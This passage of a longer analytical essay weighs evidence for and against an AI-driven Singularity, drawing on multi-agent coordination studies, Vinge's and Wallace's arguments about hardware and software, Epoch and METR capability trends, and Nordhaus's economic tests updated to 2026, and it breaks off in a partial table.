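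Mert Cemri and colleagues studied such failures more widely in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version covered 150 tasks and five systems, and found that clearer roles and better organisation were not enough to prevent failure. The later study drew on more than 1,600 records from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). It sorted the failures into 14 kinds, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, since even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if it is badly structured. These findings suggest that copies will need good organisation, but they don't show that good organisation is impossible.

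Developers increasingly use larger groups than the ones in these experiments. Mediratta and colleagues mention large swarms of agents working in parallel towards a shared goal, and cite the search for mathematical proofs as a problem where this kind of teamwork has succeeded at scale.

### Too much agreement

XiXiDu worried that minds that agreed about everything would lose the benefits of rivalry. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some evidence of this problem in present systems. On one forecasting question, agents criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. This is only one case, and human committees make the same mistake.

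Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents produced very similar work did slightly worse. The correlation was −0.14, which would account for only about 2% of the variation in success. They also tested 13 groups that mixed different models. With a coordinator, the mixed groups scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below groups made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed groups that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. So variety had little value in this experiment, and not enough to make up for including a weaker model.

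However, the tasks had known answers, and disagreement is probably more valuable when nobody knows which line of research will succeed. Copies could still pursue different ideas if someone assigned them, but they might all overlook the same idea.

### Can human communication keep up?

Wallace argued that communication technology for people had improved faster than AI for as long as computers had existed. Another user replied that such a trend need not last, just as waiting for better technology has always been the best way to colonise Alpha Centauri but can't be the best way forever. The rapid progress of AI since 2011 has made Wallace's claim harder to defend.

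His argument also compares rates of improvement, while Sotala's criterion concerns the level each kind of mind can reach. Technology has made it almost free to send a report across the world, but it has hardly changed how fast people can read one. At 240 words a minute, a person takes about seven hours to read 100,000 words. A language model can process the same report in about a minute, though it may still miss or misuse something important. People can ask AI for a summary, which saves time but loses detail. No existing technology lets people absorb information fast enough to match the machines.

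### If communication is a tenth of the cost

Someone in the 2011 thread suggested that human communication might become good enough for further improvement to matter little. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, perfecting communication can save no more than its share of the total cost. Suppose a project costs $100 million, including $10 million for meetings, messages and correcting misunderstandings. Free and perfect communication would reduce the cost to $90 million, so the same money would buy about 11% more work. In a large project where communication takes half the budget, it would halve the cost, so the same money would buy twice as much work.

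| Communication's share of a $100 million project | Cost if communication is half as expensive | A tenth as expensive | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95 million | $91 million | $90 million |
| 50% | $75 million | $55 million | $50 million |

This calculation keeps the project the same size, but people often keep teams small because communication takes time. Suppose everyone on a team spends 1% of their time dealing with each colleague. In a team of 11, each person loses 10% of the day, and the team does as much work as 9.9 people who never communicate. In a team of 51, each person loses half the day, and the team does the work of 25.5. Adding more people after that reduces the total, and a team of 81 does the work of about 16.

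If each colleague instead takes up only 0.1% of a person's time, the team of 11 does about 10% more work than before, as the argument about cost shares predicts. But the most productive team has about 500 members and does the work of 250 people, ten times the previous maximum. Reducing communication time can therefore increase output much more than its present share of working time suggests, if the work can be divided among that many people. Real organisations avoid some of this communication by splitting into departments, so this simple model exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of solving it.

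Communication and co-ordination already seem to take up more than a tenth of the work done by groups of AI agents. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, groups with a coordinator took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so about three-quarters of their turns were extra. Some of these went on repeated work, which better communication might have prevented. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but the result suggests that present agents would benefit from more efficient communication even in fairly small groups.

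### People and later models

Sotala's criteria compare digital minds with people, but these experiments mostly compare groups of agents with one agent. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members, but they did not give their tasks to pairs of programmers. Two people working on separate copies of a program without a manager would probably write some incompatible code too. A fair test would give pairs of people and pairs of agents the same requests and means of communication. It would record cost and time as well as the success rate, because agents might fail more often and still produce more working programs per day.

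Later models might also co-operate much better. Khatua and colleagues found that successful pairs sometimes divided a file by line number, or settled a disagreement by offering a clear choice between two plans. They suggest training agents in groups and rewarding them for joint success, which could make this behaviour more common. If the gap between pairs and single agents remained as wide after several generations of such training, that would be evidence against the claim that AI systems co-operate better than people. It would be weaker evidence against an advantage from copying, because a company could still give each copy a separate project that needed little co-operation.

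## What would we see if software could not make use of better hardware?

Extra speed, more processors and easy copying make a digital mind more capable only if someone can write software that takes advantage of them. Vinge thought the Singularity could plausibly fail because no one managed to write such software, and in several talks he described what people would see if that happened.

### Vinge's account of failure

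Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested that Murphy's law might defeat Moore's law. The greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, *E*, would then grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, *H*, by which he meant speed, bandwidth and memory:

*E* = *a* log *H*.

A number's logarithm rises by the same amount each time the number is multiplied by the same factor. In base 10, the logarithm of a million is 6 and the logarithm of a trillion is 12. If a program had reached its limit on hardware of power one million, and its effectiveness then grew only with the logarithm of hardware power, the hardware would have to become a million times as powerful to make the program twice as effective. The next doubling would need hardware a trillion times as powerful again.

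Vinge offered no data for this law. It is also hard to refute directly, because it sets an upper limit. If software improves quickly for ten years, programmers may only be catching up with what their hardware already allowed. The symptoms he expected are easier to check. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described them as a chain of events:

1. Writing software remains a job for software engineers.
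2. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures.
3. Demand falls for advanced hardware that nobody can use properly.
4. Manufacturers slow their improvements, so Moore's law ends even though there may be no obvious physical barrier.
5. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers.

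Simple, regular structures such as data storage would be the last to stop improving. People would have excellent entertainment and enormous databases, but not the software to make good use of the data. By 2040 they would look back on an "Age of Failed Dreams". Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

In his 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge described the same link between software and demand more hopefully, expecting demand for better hardware to last as long as programmers could exploit it. He also borrowed Hanson's image of the tasks that only people can do as land and machines as a rising sea. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s it had become an archipelago. If machines stopped taking over new tasks for many years while computers kept improving, that would be another sign of failure.

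In an earlier version of the account, in 1993, Vinge wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. Clock speeds did level off at almost exactly that time, but the cause was heat, and demand for chips kept growing. A plateau in hardware therefore counts as Vinge's symptom only if demand weakens first.

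### The symptoms in 2026

The first symptom, that programming is still done by humans, looks weaker than it did two years ago. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google has reported a figure of 75% for its own code.

These figures are weak evidence, both because the two companies sell AI and because the share of code AI writes doesn't measure the share of work it does. Suppose an engineer writes 200 lines a day and then starts using a tool that adds 800 lines of routine tests. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer still does as much work as before. Compilers have produced nearly all machine instructions for decades without putting programmers out of work. The evidence would be stronger if people with no training could order large programs,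 use them for years and never need an engineer to repair them.

Even so, a rise from a few per cent to 80% in little more than a year does not fit the failure Vinge described. If software could not make use of better hardware, the companies with the most computing power should have been unable to automate even routine programming.

The second symptom concerns ambitious projects. Large language models are the biggest attempt so far to turn hardware into ability, and they have improved as their training runs have grown. Khatua and colleagues found something closer to the symptom when they tested pairs of coding agents, because adding a second agent roughly halved the success rate. In Vinge's scenario, such failures get worse as hardware improves, which researchers could check by giving each new generation of agents the same large projects and more computing power. If the success rate fell or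 stayed flat over several generations, the second symptom would have appeared.

Vinge mentioned two related symptoms in his USENIX talk. One was software bloat with less and less payoff. The companies' code figures cannot rule this out, because they measure the amount of code and not its usefulness. He called the other Edelson's law: the number of inventions that people could make but don't grows exponentially, though nobody can count them.

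Demand for hardware is the clearest test, and so far it has risen. In Vinge's scenario, manufacturers would have chips they could not sell. Instead, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* that $89 billion of that revenue came from data centres. Developers complain of too few chips and too little electricity.

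But high spending is compatible with the logarithmic law. If the price of computing power halved in the time it took hardware to double, each equal step in effectiveness would cost the same as the last, and customers might keep paying indefinitely. At present, the power used in the largest training runs grows much faster than its price falls, so each step costs more than the last, which companies will accept if they expect each step to be worth more.

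Buyers' expectations could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed for years. Capital spending therefore reflects what well-informed buyers believe about software, which is some evidence of what software can do but not a measurement of it. A collapse in orders would count heavily against a Singularity if manufacturers could still make better chips and buyers said they had no use for them, but much less if credit had become scarce or governments had restricted data centres.

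Moore's law has slowed, but there are clear physical obstacles, since the thinnest layers inside a transistor are now only a few atoms thick. Present hardware does resemble Vinge's scenario in one way. Single cores improve slowly while graphics processors, which consist of thousands of identical units, improve quickly, and he expected simple, regular structures to keep improving longest. Unlike in his scenario, software can now use these structures, and most of the demand for them comes from AI.

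### The curve of capability

Wallace proposed a broader rule in a 2010 essay on the "curve of capability", which he later cited in the exchange with Sotala. In the late 1980s he had added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer, and about twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but both felt equally useful because each doubled the memory he had. He concluded that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same increase in capability.

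Chess fits this rule, since each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. Go was an exception for a time. Its best programs in the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them played no better on a faster computer, which is a small-scale example of the failure Vinge described, where software cannot make use of better hardware. In the late 2000s, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games that start with it. Each doubling of computing power then brought Go programs a similar gain in rating.

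Wallace saw the same pattern in rockets, in the time it takes to write a program and in animal brains. His most important example was chip design, because it already involves feedback. Each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, but designing the next generation in the same time takes twice as much computing power. So the feedback had produced steady exponential growth, with no explosion.

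Human beings appear to be an exception to the rule. Over five or six million years, our ancestors' brains grew about threefold, just over one and a half doublings, and people went from occupying a small niche to dominating the planet. Wallace's explanation was that the apes were lopsided, with superb perception, movement and social reasoning but no ability to think in symbols. Once evolution added that ability, the others became far more useful.

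He doubted that AI could make a similar jump. Engineers would have to neglect some vital ability for a long time and then add it to a system that was advanced in every other way, and he believed people were working on every promising approach. Even if it happened, rivals would copy the idea, as engineers routinely do and as other animals could not do with human genes. A small group would therefore be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

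Yudkowsky replied that Wallace had given no reason to think this was the only such jump, and that the ability to rewrite one's own code might bring another. A different reader pointed to the large differences in achievement between people whose brains are about the same size. Wallace answered that the gap between an IQ of 130 and one of 180 seemed smaller than the gap between 80 and 130, but another reader cited data in which scientific success and income kept rising well beyond 130.

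A third objection was that language mattered mainly because it let people pool what they knew. If so, the human exception came from better communication as well as from a better brain. Digital minds that could pass on skills by copying files might then be a second exception. Experiments so far don't show this, and the agents in them often fail to use each other's messages.

Events since 2010 only partly support Wallace. Neural networks were out of fashion when he wrote, but after 2012 they transformed one field of AI after another, which looks like a neglected approach turning out to be vital. However, this took more than a decade, and dozens of companies shared in it, as he would have expected. The fast catch-up progress that MIRI measured also supports his point about copying. That point counts against a takeover by one small group, but not against an intelligence explosion involving many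 groups.

Present AI systems also have uneven abilities. They read thousands of times as fast as people, but need far more text than a child does to learn a language. If they gained an important missing ability, such as lasting learning from a few examples, their other abilities might suddenly become more useful. Evidence for such a jump would be a large improvement on many unrelated tasks after a single change in method, without a matching increase in computing power.

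### Two laws in one

A reader noticed that Wallace's rule was ambiguous, because "the same increase" could mean the same amount or the same percentage. If it meant the same amount, the rule would be Vinge's logarithmic law. Wallace said he meant a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which is a power law, in which each doubling of resources multiplies capability by a fixed factor.

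Capability grows very differently under the two laws. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 10 and its computing power doubles ten times. Its capability reaches 20 if each doubling adds 1, but about 290 if each doubling multiplies capability by 1.4.

Chess fits both a logarithmic law and a power law, depending on how we measure performance. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, the rating grows logarithmically, but the expected odds of winning grow about 1.4-fold with each doubling, which is a power law. We can't tell from the chess program which description is right.

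Wallace expected steady exponential growth at best wherever machines already help to improve machines, as in chip design and programming tools. He said that sustained growth at a rising percentage rate in these areas would prove him wrong. This is a better test than most in the LessWrong exchange, though a critic would have to specify which quantity is growing.

### What follows if the logarithmic law is true

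Suppose that capability is *a* log *C*, where *C* is computing power, and that *C* grows fivefold a year, a little faster than the largest training runs have been growing. Capability then rises by the same amount, *a* log 5, every year, so there is no intelligence explosion.

The steps would get smaller if the growth of computing power slowed, as it eventually must. If spending rose by 77% a year from $725 billion, it would pass $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output, in about nine years. If computing power then grew by only 50% a year, capability would rise at a quarter of its former rate.

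This calculation leaves out feedback. More capable systems might speed up chip production, and the result would then depend on the size of the speedup. The table assumes that each fivefold increase in computing power adds 10 points of capability, and that capability starts at 100 points with computing power initially growing fivefold a year. It shows the time needed for each further 100 points, with the growth rate measured in fivefold increases per year.

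| Effect of capability on the growth of computing power | From 100 to 200 | From 200 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| Growth rate rises in proportion to capability | 7 years | 4 years |
| Growth rate doubles with every 20 points | Just under 4 years | About six weeks |

So a logarithmic law does not rule out an explosion in theory, but in every row, going from 100 points to 300 takes about a hundred trillion times as much computing power. In the last row, most of that power would have to be added within a few weeks, and no factory could build chips that fast. If the law held, an explosion would have to come mainly from better algorithms, which raise capability without more chips.

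In January 2018, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, published a blog post that considered what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. According to the post, chess ratings rose steadily over more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. If machine design worked the same way, the speed of progress would be proportional to the logarithm of the designers' intelligence. With base-10 logarithms, a machine of intelligence 1,000 would make progress only three times as fast as one of intelligence 10. After a time *T*, intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

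The post calls this kind of diminishing return very plausible but concedes that nobody can be sure. Its argument weakens Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. But it assumes that the rating is the natural measure of skill. If the designers' output behaved like the odds of winning, which grow by a fixed factor with each step in rating, the same chess history would suggest much stronger feedback.

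### Two measurements of recent progress

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *s* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. With *s* = 1, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and one two units higher scores 88%. Epoch then converts the abilities to a more convenient scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 125.8 points, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

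Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. If the score depended only on the logarithm of computing power, computing power would have to grow much faster to explain that acceleration, for instance about 15-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Training runs do not seem to have grown that fast. But developers also found better methods and began to let models reason at length before answering, which uses additional computing power that isn't counted in the size of a training run.

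Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models helps to separate the effect of hardware from that of better methods. On their scale, which resembles Epoch's, fivefold yearly growth in computing power adds about 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods added about 0.30. A logarithmic law may describe hardware's contribution, but on these figures that contribution is only about half of the progress.

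Since the acceleration in 2024, the index has risen at a fairly constant rate. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 points in September 2026, 17 more than GPT-5 had reached about thirteen months earlier. This steady rate is mild evidence against an explosion already under way, but very little evidence about what would happen if AI systems took over most of the research.

The other measurement comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It records how long skilled people take to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. From the results it estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes in half its attempts. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since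 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its model, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Other estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

Time horizons have limits as evidence:

- METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that level.
- The tasks are tidier than most real work, and a system that fails half the time would be useless for many jobs.
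- The length of a task depends on who does it. METR found that engineers who maintained its own code were about ten times as fast at tasks from that code as the outsiders it hired. A ten-hour task for one group was a one-hour task for the other.

Both measurements began rising faster in about 2024, but they may not be independent. Many tests of long reasoning appeared around when developers began training models to reason. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, steady progress would look like acceleration. METR's collection also joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, which could bend its trend at a similar point. Retesting old and new models on one large set of new tasks, with the same mix of tasks at every level of difficulty, would show how much of the acceleration is real.

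### Why the scale decides the verdict

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons largely describe the same events, although a graph of the index looks like steady progress and a graph of the horizons in hours looks like an explosion. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the task's difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon is therefore an equal step in ability, like a gain of a fixed number of points on Epoch's index.

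From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24.2 points and the horizon doubled almost six times, so one doubling corresponds to roughly four points. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles about every 100 days, which is close to what METR measured directly.

It isn't obvious whether capability should be measured in hours or in doublings of the time horizon. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability is proportional to hours, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, compared with about six between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But businesses pay for work by the hour, and a system that can be left alone for twelve hours may be worth much more than twice as much to them as one that needs attention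 after five.

The relevant scale for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research a system can do. Suppose every 15 points on Epoch's index doubled the research that AI systems do in a year. A straight line on the index would then mean exponential growth in research, and whether progress accelerated would depend on how quickly ideas got harder to find. If every 15 points instead added the equivalent of a thousand researchers, the same straight line would mean much weaker feedback. We can't tell from the index which case is right, because it isn't based on measurements of research.

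Both believers and sceptics can therefore find a scale that suits them. Wallace's equal steps and the believers' doublings often describe the same data. Unless someone explains why the chosen scale is the right one, a straight line on a graph of ratings or index points is poor evidence against a Singularity, and an exponential curve in hours is poor evidence for one.

A complete halt in the best systems' improvement would be different, because it would show up on every scale that ranks them in the same order, whatever the size of its steps. Suppose developers multiplied computing power by a hundred over several years and kept looking for better methods, but their new models did no better than the old ones on tasks that were still far from solved. That would be strong evidence for the kind of failure Vinge described.

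## What should the economy show before a Singularity?

Economic statistics also measure what computers have achieved, but in dollars of output instead of index points or hours. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, worked out how American statistics should look if computing were about to transform the economy. He had circulated a first draft in 2015, and the journal version is Nordhaus (2021). He defined the Singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, so a superhuman machine that stayed in a laboratory would not qualify.

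### Why substitution matters

The price of computing has fallen very rapidly for more than half a century, while the economy as a whole has kept growing at about its usual pace. Nordhaus attributes this to the fact that production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people also need things other than information, such as food. Cheap information can therefore transform the economy only if it can substitute for these other inputs and goods.

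Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how far buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, companies use twice as much computing per worker, so they divide their spending between the two as before. If it is 1.25, they use about 2.4 times as much, and spending on computing rises by 19% relative to wages. If it is 0.8, they use about 1.7 times as much, and spending on computing falls by 13% relative to wages.

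Over a long period, small differences in elasticity have very large effects. Let *K* be the amount of capital (equipment, software and buildings), *A* its efficiency and *L* the amount of labour. If capital starts with 30% of income, and *AK* and *L* both start at 1, a standard formula for output is

*Y* = [0.3(*AK*)^ρ + 0.7*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes (*AK*)^0.3 × *L*^0.7. The table shows what happens if *AK* grows a millionfold while the number of workers stays the same.

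| Elasticity | Growth in output | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9 times | 1% |
| 1 | 63 times | 30% |
| 1.25 | About 4,800 times | 87% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, even infinite computing would raise output to only about 4.2 times its starting level. The work that still needs people limits output, much as the serial part of a program limits its speedup in Amdahl's law.

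Growth accelerates when the elasticity is above 1. In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = α × (growth of *A* + growth of *K*) + (1 − α) × growth of *L*,

where α is capital's share of income. Elastic substitution pushes α towards 1, so the fast-growing input counts for more and more of the total. Companies also make new capital out of part of their output, so more output brings more capital. Once α is close to 1, capital grows at a rate proportional to *A*. If *A* rises by 10% a year, the growth rate itself then doubles about every seven years. Output never becomes infinite at a particular date, as it does in Solomonoff's equations, but its growth rate has no upper limit. With an elasticity below 1, α shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the labour force.

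Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more efficient each year. Growth climbs for decades and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, because total income grows much faster than workers' share of it falls.

This is a Singularity without an intelligence explosion. Efficiency improves by the same 10% every year, and no machine gets better at designing machines. Growth accelerates only because capital accumulates and replaces labour.

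Cheap information could also speed up growth by changing what people buy. The economist William Baumol argued that spending tends to shift towards services such as live music, where productivity hardly rises, and that this slows the economy. If spending shifted towards information goods instead, growth would speed up, but only to the rate at which those goods improve. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by around 0.1 percentage points a year. For 1990 to 2013, he found weak evidence of the opposite.

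### The tests and their results

The 2017 version has six tests of whether capital is taking over production.

| Test | Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
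| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Software, research and similar assets rose from 4.6% in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Productivity growth outside the computer industry | Rising, if statistics miss gains in computing | No broad acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Negative |

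The elasticity is hard to estimate because new technology can change how much capital companies want even when prices stay the same. Nordhaus got 1.08 by assuming that technology favours neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 by allowing for a steady drift towards one of them. Earlier estimates also vary, from about 0.7 to 1.25. This range covers every row of the table above, from an economy that barely quadruples to one that grows several thousandfold.

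The economy only narrowly passed the information capital test. Information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, while software and research grew. From 2000 to 2015, spending on computers did not keep pace with their falling prices, so the trend for hardware had become the opposite of what growth requires.

The productivity test outside the computer industry addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of its progress. If airlines bought computers that were far better than the statistics show, their measured productivity would jump, because they would seem to produce much more from the same inputs. Nordhaus looked for such jumps across many industries and found rapid productivity growth mainly in computer manufacturing.

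He also estimated how much growth the statistics could miss in the information goods that consumers buy, which were about 2.5% of the economy. He wrote that an error of 10% a year, his upper bound, would make measured total productivity growth 0.025 percentage points too low. This seems to be a slip, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. An error of that size would matter when total productivity is growing by only 1.0% a year, but a constant error couldn't hide an acceleration, because measured growth would still rise.

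In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and estimated that the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that the Singularity was not near. In the introduction to the journal version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls the conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

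Summaries that report four failures out of six count the ambiguous elasticity result as a failure. But the list of tests varies. Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes another draft, in which four of six predictions have the wrong sign and the elasticity is considered separately. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which followed the journal publication, also lists six tests, but they include faster falls in the price of capital and faster wage growth. One participant counted seven tests and five failures. Two trends pass in every count, and both are about a century from their threshold.

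### What has changed by 2026?

The productivity test looks more favorable to a Singularity than it did. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The newer rate would double output per hour in 32 years instead of 47.

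The slowdown that Nordhaus observed has therefore ended, but growth has only returned to normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average growth in output per hour since 1947 at 2.1% a year. Growth isn't rising steadily either, since it was 2.1% both in 2025 and over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour also tends to grow faster than the measure Nordhaus used, because it rises when companies give each worker more equipment.

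AI may have contributed to the recent improvement in productivity growth, but national averages can't show how much. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked fast growth in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But the annual rate then dropped from about 5% to 1.6% in the next quarter, and single quarters often vary this much. The period with the better average also starts in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and includes the upheaval of the pandemic. Some of the improvement comes from a revision in March 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. This helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that adopted it at different times.

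Capital's share of income has continued to rise. Labour received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.0% for everything else. If that remainder rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in about 70 years, close to his projected date of roughly 2100. To reach 80% by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year, five times as fast.

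Cheap machines don't seem to have caused the latest part of this rise. In the business sector, labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.4% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the price of that output rose by 4.7%. This reduced labour's share by about 3%. If prices had risen by 2.0%, as they did the year before, with the same rise in labour costs, the share would have fallen by only 0.6%. Most of the fall therefore came from higher prices. Abundant information capital should push prices down, unless the companies that own it can keep the savings as profit.

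Wages don't fit Nordhaus's model either. In the model, pay grows faster and faster even as labour's share shrinks, but real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. A rising capital share combined with slow wage growth fits other explanations at least as well, such as companies gaining more power to raise prices.

AI companies' capital spending has probably reversed the decline in information equipment's share of capital, though even $725 billion a year is only about 1% of a private capital stock worth perhaps $70 trillion. If computing's share of total spending rises while the price of a given amount of computing falls, that shows elastic substitution. Rising spending alone does not, because spending also rises when a shortage makes chips more expensive.

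### How much do the tests depend on the model?

Hanson's post is mostly favourable to Nordhaus, although he is sometimes cited as a critic. He pointed out that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible economic model of a Singularity, but he thought it set a good standard for later work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. His title refers to the failure of the model's predictions. Hanson also said that the best estimates put the elasticity below 1, which is a firmer claim than Nordhaus's 2017 conclusion that it is close to 1.

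Nordhaus's results count against growth through the accumulation of ordinary information capital, but much less against Good's feedback process. In growth models where AI automates research, growth can accelerate because technology improves faster, whatever the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour in the rest of the economy. Nordhaus noted that these models work by a different mechanism.

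A participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and made strong assumptions about how technology would change. The same person still accepted the results as evidence against a Singularity soon and, based only on economic arguments of this kind, suggested that the probability of one by 2100 was below 50%. Another participant compared the paper with a projection by David Roodman, who fitted a curve to long-run economic growth. Roodman's method needs fewer assumptions about production, but it assumes that whatever caused past acceleration will continue.

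The assumption of a constant elasticity is a more serious problem. Nordhaus acknowledged that the elasticity could change, and his own example shows that it could do so suddenly. Reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but removing the last pilot eliminates the need for pilots' labour. Statistics from two-pilot aircraft would be of little use for predicting the effect of the change to drones. Similarly, the estimates for 1948 to 2014 cover a period when computers could do parts of many jobs but very few whole ones.

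The elasticity might also stay low in an economy with very capable AI. Nordhaus cited work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which innovation keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines. As long as some essential tasks need people, those tasks will limit growth. Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, but called this highly speculative.

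### Would the economy give any warning?

An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies without affecting these statistics. National accounts value most of the software and research that a company produces for its own use at the cost of producing it. If a laboratory's AI systems did ten times as much research for the same money, measured output would hardly change. Rising sales would also take time to have a visible effect. If AI companies produced 0.5% of national output and doubled their production in a year, they would add only half a percentage point to growth.

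The figures also arrive late. The first estimate of productivity for July to September 2026 came out on 5 November, 127 days after the quarter began. A hard takeoff that started on 1 July and lasted 100 hours would have ended four months before that estimate. Nordhaus thought the approach of a Singularity would "flash warning signals" and leave people time to plan. This holds in his simulation, where growth rises for decades, but the early warning depends on the gradual mechanism he assumed.

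A slower transition could also be under way before it appears in the statistics, because businesses take time to learn how to use a new technology. Factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and methods. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Weak productivity growth in 2026 may therefore reflect companies' use of AI from several years earlier.

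This lag could reasonably explain a few years of ordinary growth, but without a time limit it could explain any result. Suppose someone expects an AI system's effects to appear within ten years. If systems could do most office work by 2028 and productivity was still growing by 2% a year in 2038, that person should give up the claim that such systems transform the economy. AI might spread faster than electricity did, since companies can install software without rebuilding a factory, and the systems could help with the installation.

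Ordinary growth is thus stronger evidence against some versions of the Singularity than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that growth of about 2% has a probability of 0.95 if no Singularity is coming within five years. If a transition through widespread use of AI is coming, the probability of such growth might be 0.6, because some effects should already be visible. Someone who gave this transition a 50% chance would lower it to 39%. If an explosion that starts inside a laboratory is coming, the probability of such growth might be 0.9, and a 50% chance would fall only to 49%.

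| Economic sign | When it should appear | What a negative result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing | Early, because companies buy equipment before they earn from it | A transition that needs far more chips than now exist |
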